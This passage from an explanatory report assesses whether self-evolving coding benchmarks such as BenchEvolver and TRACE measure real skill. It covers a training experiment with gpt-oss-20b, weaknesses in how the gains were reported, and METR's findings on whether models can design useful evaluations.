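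A useful study would test around 40 agents on evolved tasks and on new, equally difficult tasks that people wrote independently. With 40 agents, a measured correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of scores would have a confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.89. The human-made set could be much smaller than the evolved one, as long as its scores are reliable enough to rank the agents. LiveCodeBench-Plus already allows a limited version of this comparison because it mixes evolved problems with 27 difficult human-made ones. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether the evolved problems favour particular models, although with so few human-made problems, only large differences would be detectable.

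### What models learn from evolved tasks

Another way to find out what evolved tasks measure is to train a model on them. If the model then gets better at human-made tasks, the two kinds of task must require some of the same skills. If it improves only on other evolved tasks, it has probably learned patterns specific to the task generator.

BenchEvolver ran such an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that both wrote the evolved tasks and trained on them. It started with 880 LiveCodeBench problems from before January 2025. The model evolved problems that it had solved in all five initial attempts, and BenchEvolver kept a new version only if the model solved it less often but at least once. This produced 586 evolved problems from 404 seeds.

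They then trained copies of the model on the seeds, the evolved problems or both. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and an attempt earned full reward only if the program passed every test. Training made the model more likely to produce attempts that scored above the average of the 16 and less likely to produce the others. The table shows Pass@1 in percent on three benchmarks not used in training, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

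| Training set | 80 hard human-made problems | 96 easier human-made problems | 35 evolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
| Seeds | 45.1 (+5.1) | 70.8 (+6.2) | 33.7 (+3.2) |
| Evolved problems | 47.6 (+7.6) | 71.8 (+7.2) | 38.2 (+7.8) |
| Both | 48.7 (+8.7) | 72.9 (+8.3) | 37.3 (+6.9) |

The hard problems come from a later version of LiveCodeBench and the easier ones from LiveCodeBench-Pro, another contest benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the evolved problems in the last column, so the model had not seen tasks from that generator.

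Training on BenchEvolver's evolved problems improved results on both human-made tests, so the model learned more than the style of generated tasks. This supports the validity of the evolved problems, since at least some of what they require is useful for problems that people wrote. In the MuSR result described earlier, by contrast, the gains didn't carry over to a related test.

It is less certain how much better evolved problems are than seeds. Their advantage was 4.6 points on the evolved test, 2.5 on the hard human-made problems and 1.0 on the easier ones. This pattern is consistent with a mix of ability that carries over to human-made problems and familiarity with generated tasks. But each advantage amounts to only one or two problems, since one problem is worth 2.9 points on the evolved test, 1.25 on the hard test and about 1 on the easier one.

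How the developers chose these scores adds to the uncertainty. They trained each version twice and tested it at several stages. For every test, they reported the stage with the highest average score, which makes all the gains look larger and favors versions whose scores fluctuate more. Choosing the stage on a separate set of problems would have avoided this. *BenchEvolver* also reports that training on both sets improved scores by 70.7% more than training on seeds alone, but on the test in question the difference is 3.6 points, or about three problems out of 80.

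Using a different generator for the evolved test rules out only some forms of familiarity. The developers argue that the gains can't simply be due to habits of gpt-oss-20b, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the test. However, both models followed BenchEvolver's instructions. For example, the problem statement must give limits for every variable and explain which answer to choose when several are equally good. The solution must depend on one main algorithmic idea that makes the simpler method fail. A model that practises on hundreds of such problems may learn to expect these features, whichever model wrote them.

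The advantage over seeds may also have nothing to do with evolution. The model had already solved at least 404 of the 880 seeds five times out of five, so it had little to learn from them. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 44% of cases. No attempt is then better than the average, so training changes nothing. Harder human-made problems would have avoided this too. Isolating the effect of evolution would require a control group trained on human-made problems that are as difficult for the model as the evolved ones.

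If a self-evolving benchmark publishes its tasks, developers can train on them, which is another reason to test models on a second, human-made benchmark.

### Real work and AI-designed tests

A benchmark can agree with other tests and still predict performance on real work poorly if they all leave out the same things. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes a possible example. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check.

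Experts disagree on what this gap means. The real tasks may just be harder, in which case harder benchmarks would predict real work better. Or skill at tasks with a clear right answer may carry over only partly to tasks without one, such as choosing a promising research project. Self-evolving benchmarks mostly address the first possibility. TRACE and BenchEvolver both require results that a program can check, so even if their tasks become much harder, they can't cover work whose success is a matter of judgement.

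METR has also tested whether models can design useful evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful.

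However, the models are improving: METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can reach the bar without being one METR would want to use. The staff were also judging how useful the designs were to one organisation with high standards, not measuring validity.

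METR's test is harder than the task most self-evolving benchmarks give their generators. A model that designs an evaluation from scratch has to decide what is worth measuring and what counts as success. BenchEvolver's generator starts with a problem that people considered worth solving, and it inherits the programming format and scoring method. The experts' good ratings of its problems are therefore compatible with METR's result.

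TRACE gives its generator more freedom. When the generator turned a lookup into a calculus problem, it decided what the task should measure as well as its difficulty. METR's staff found models weakest at decisions of that kind, so people should review any change in the tested ability, even if the generator handles the rest of the process.
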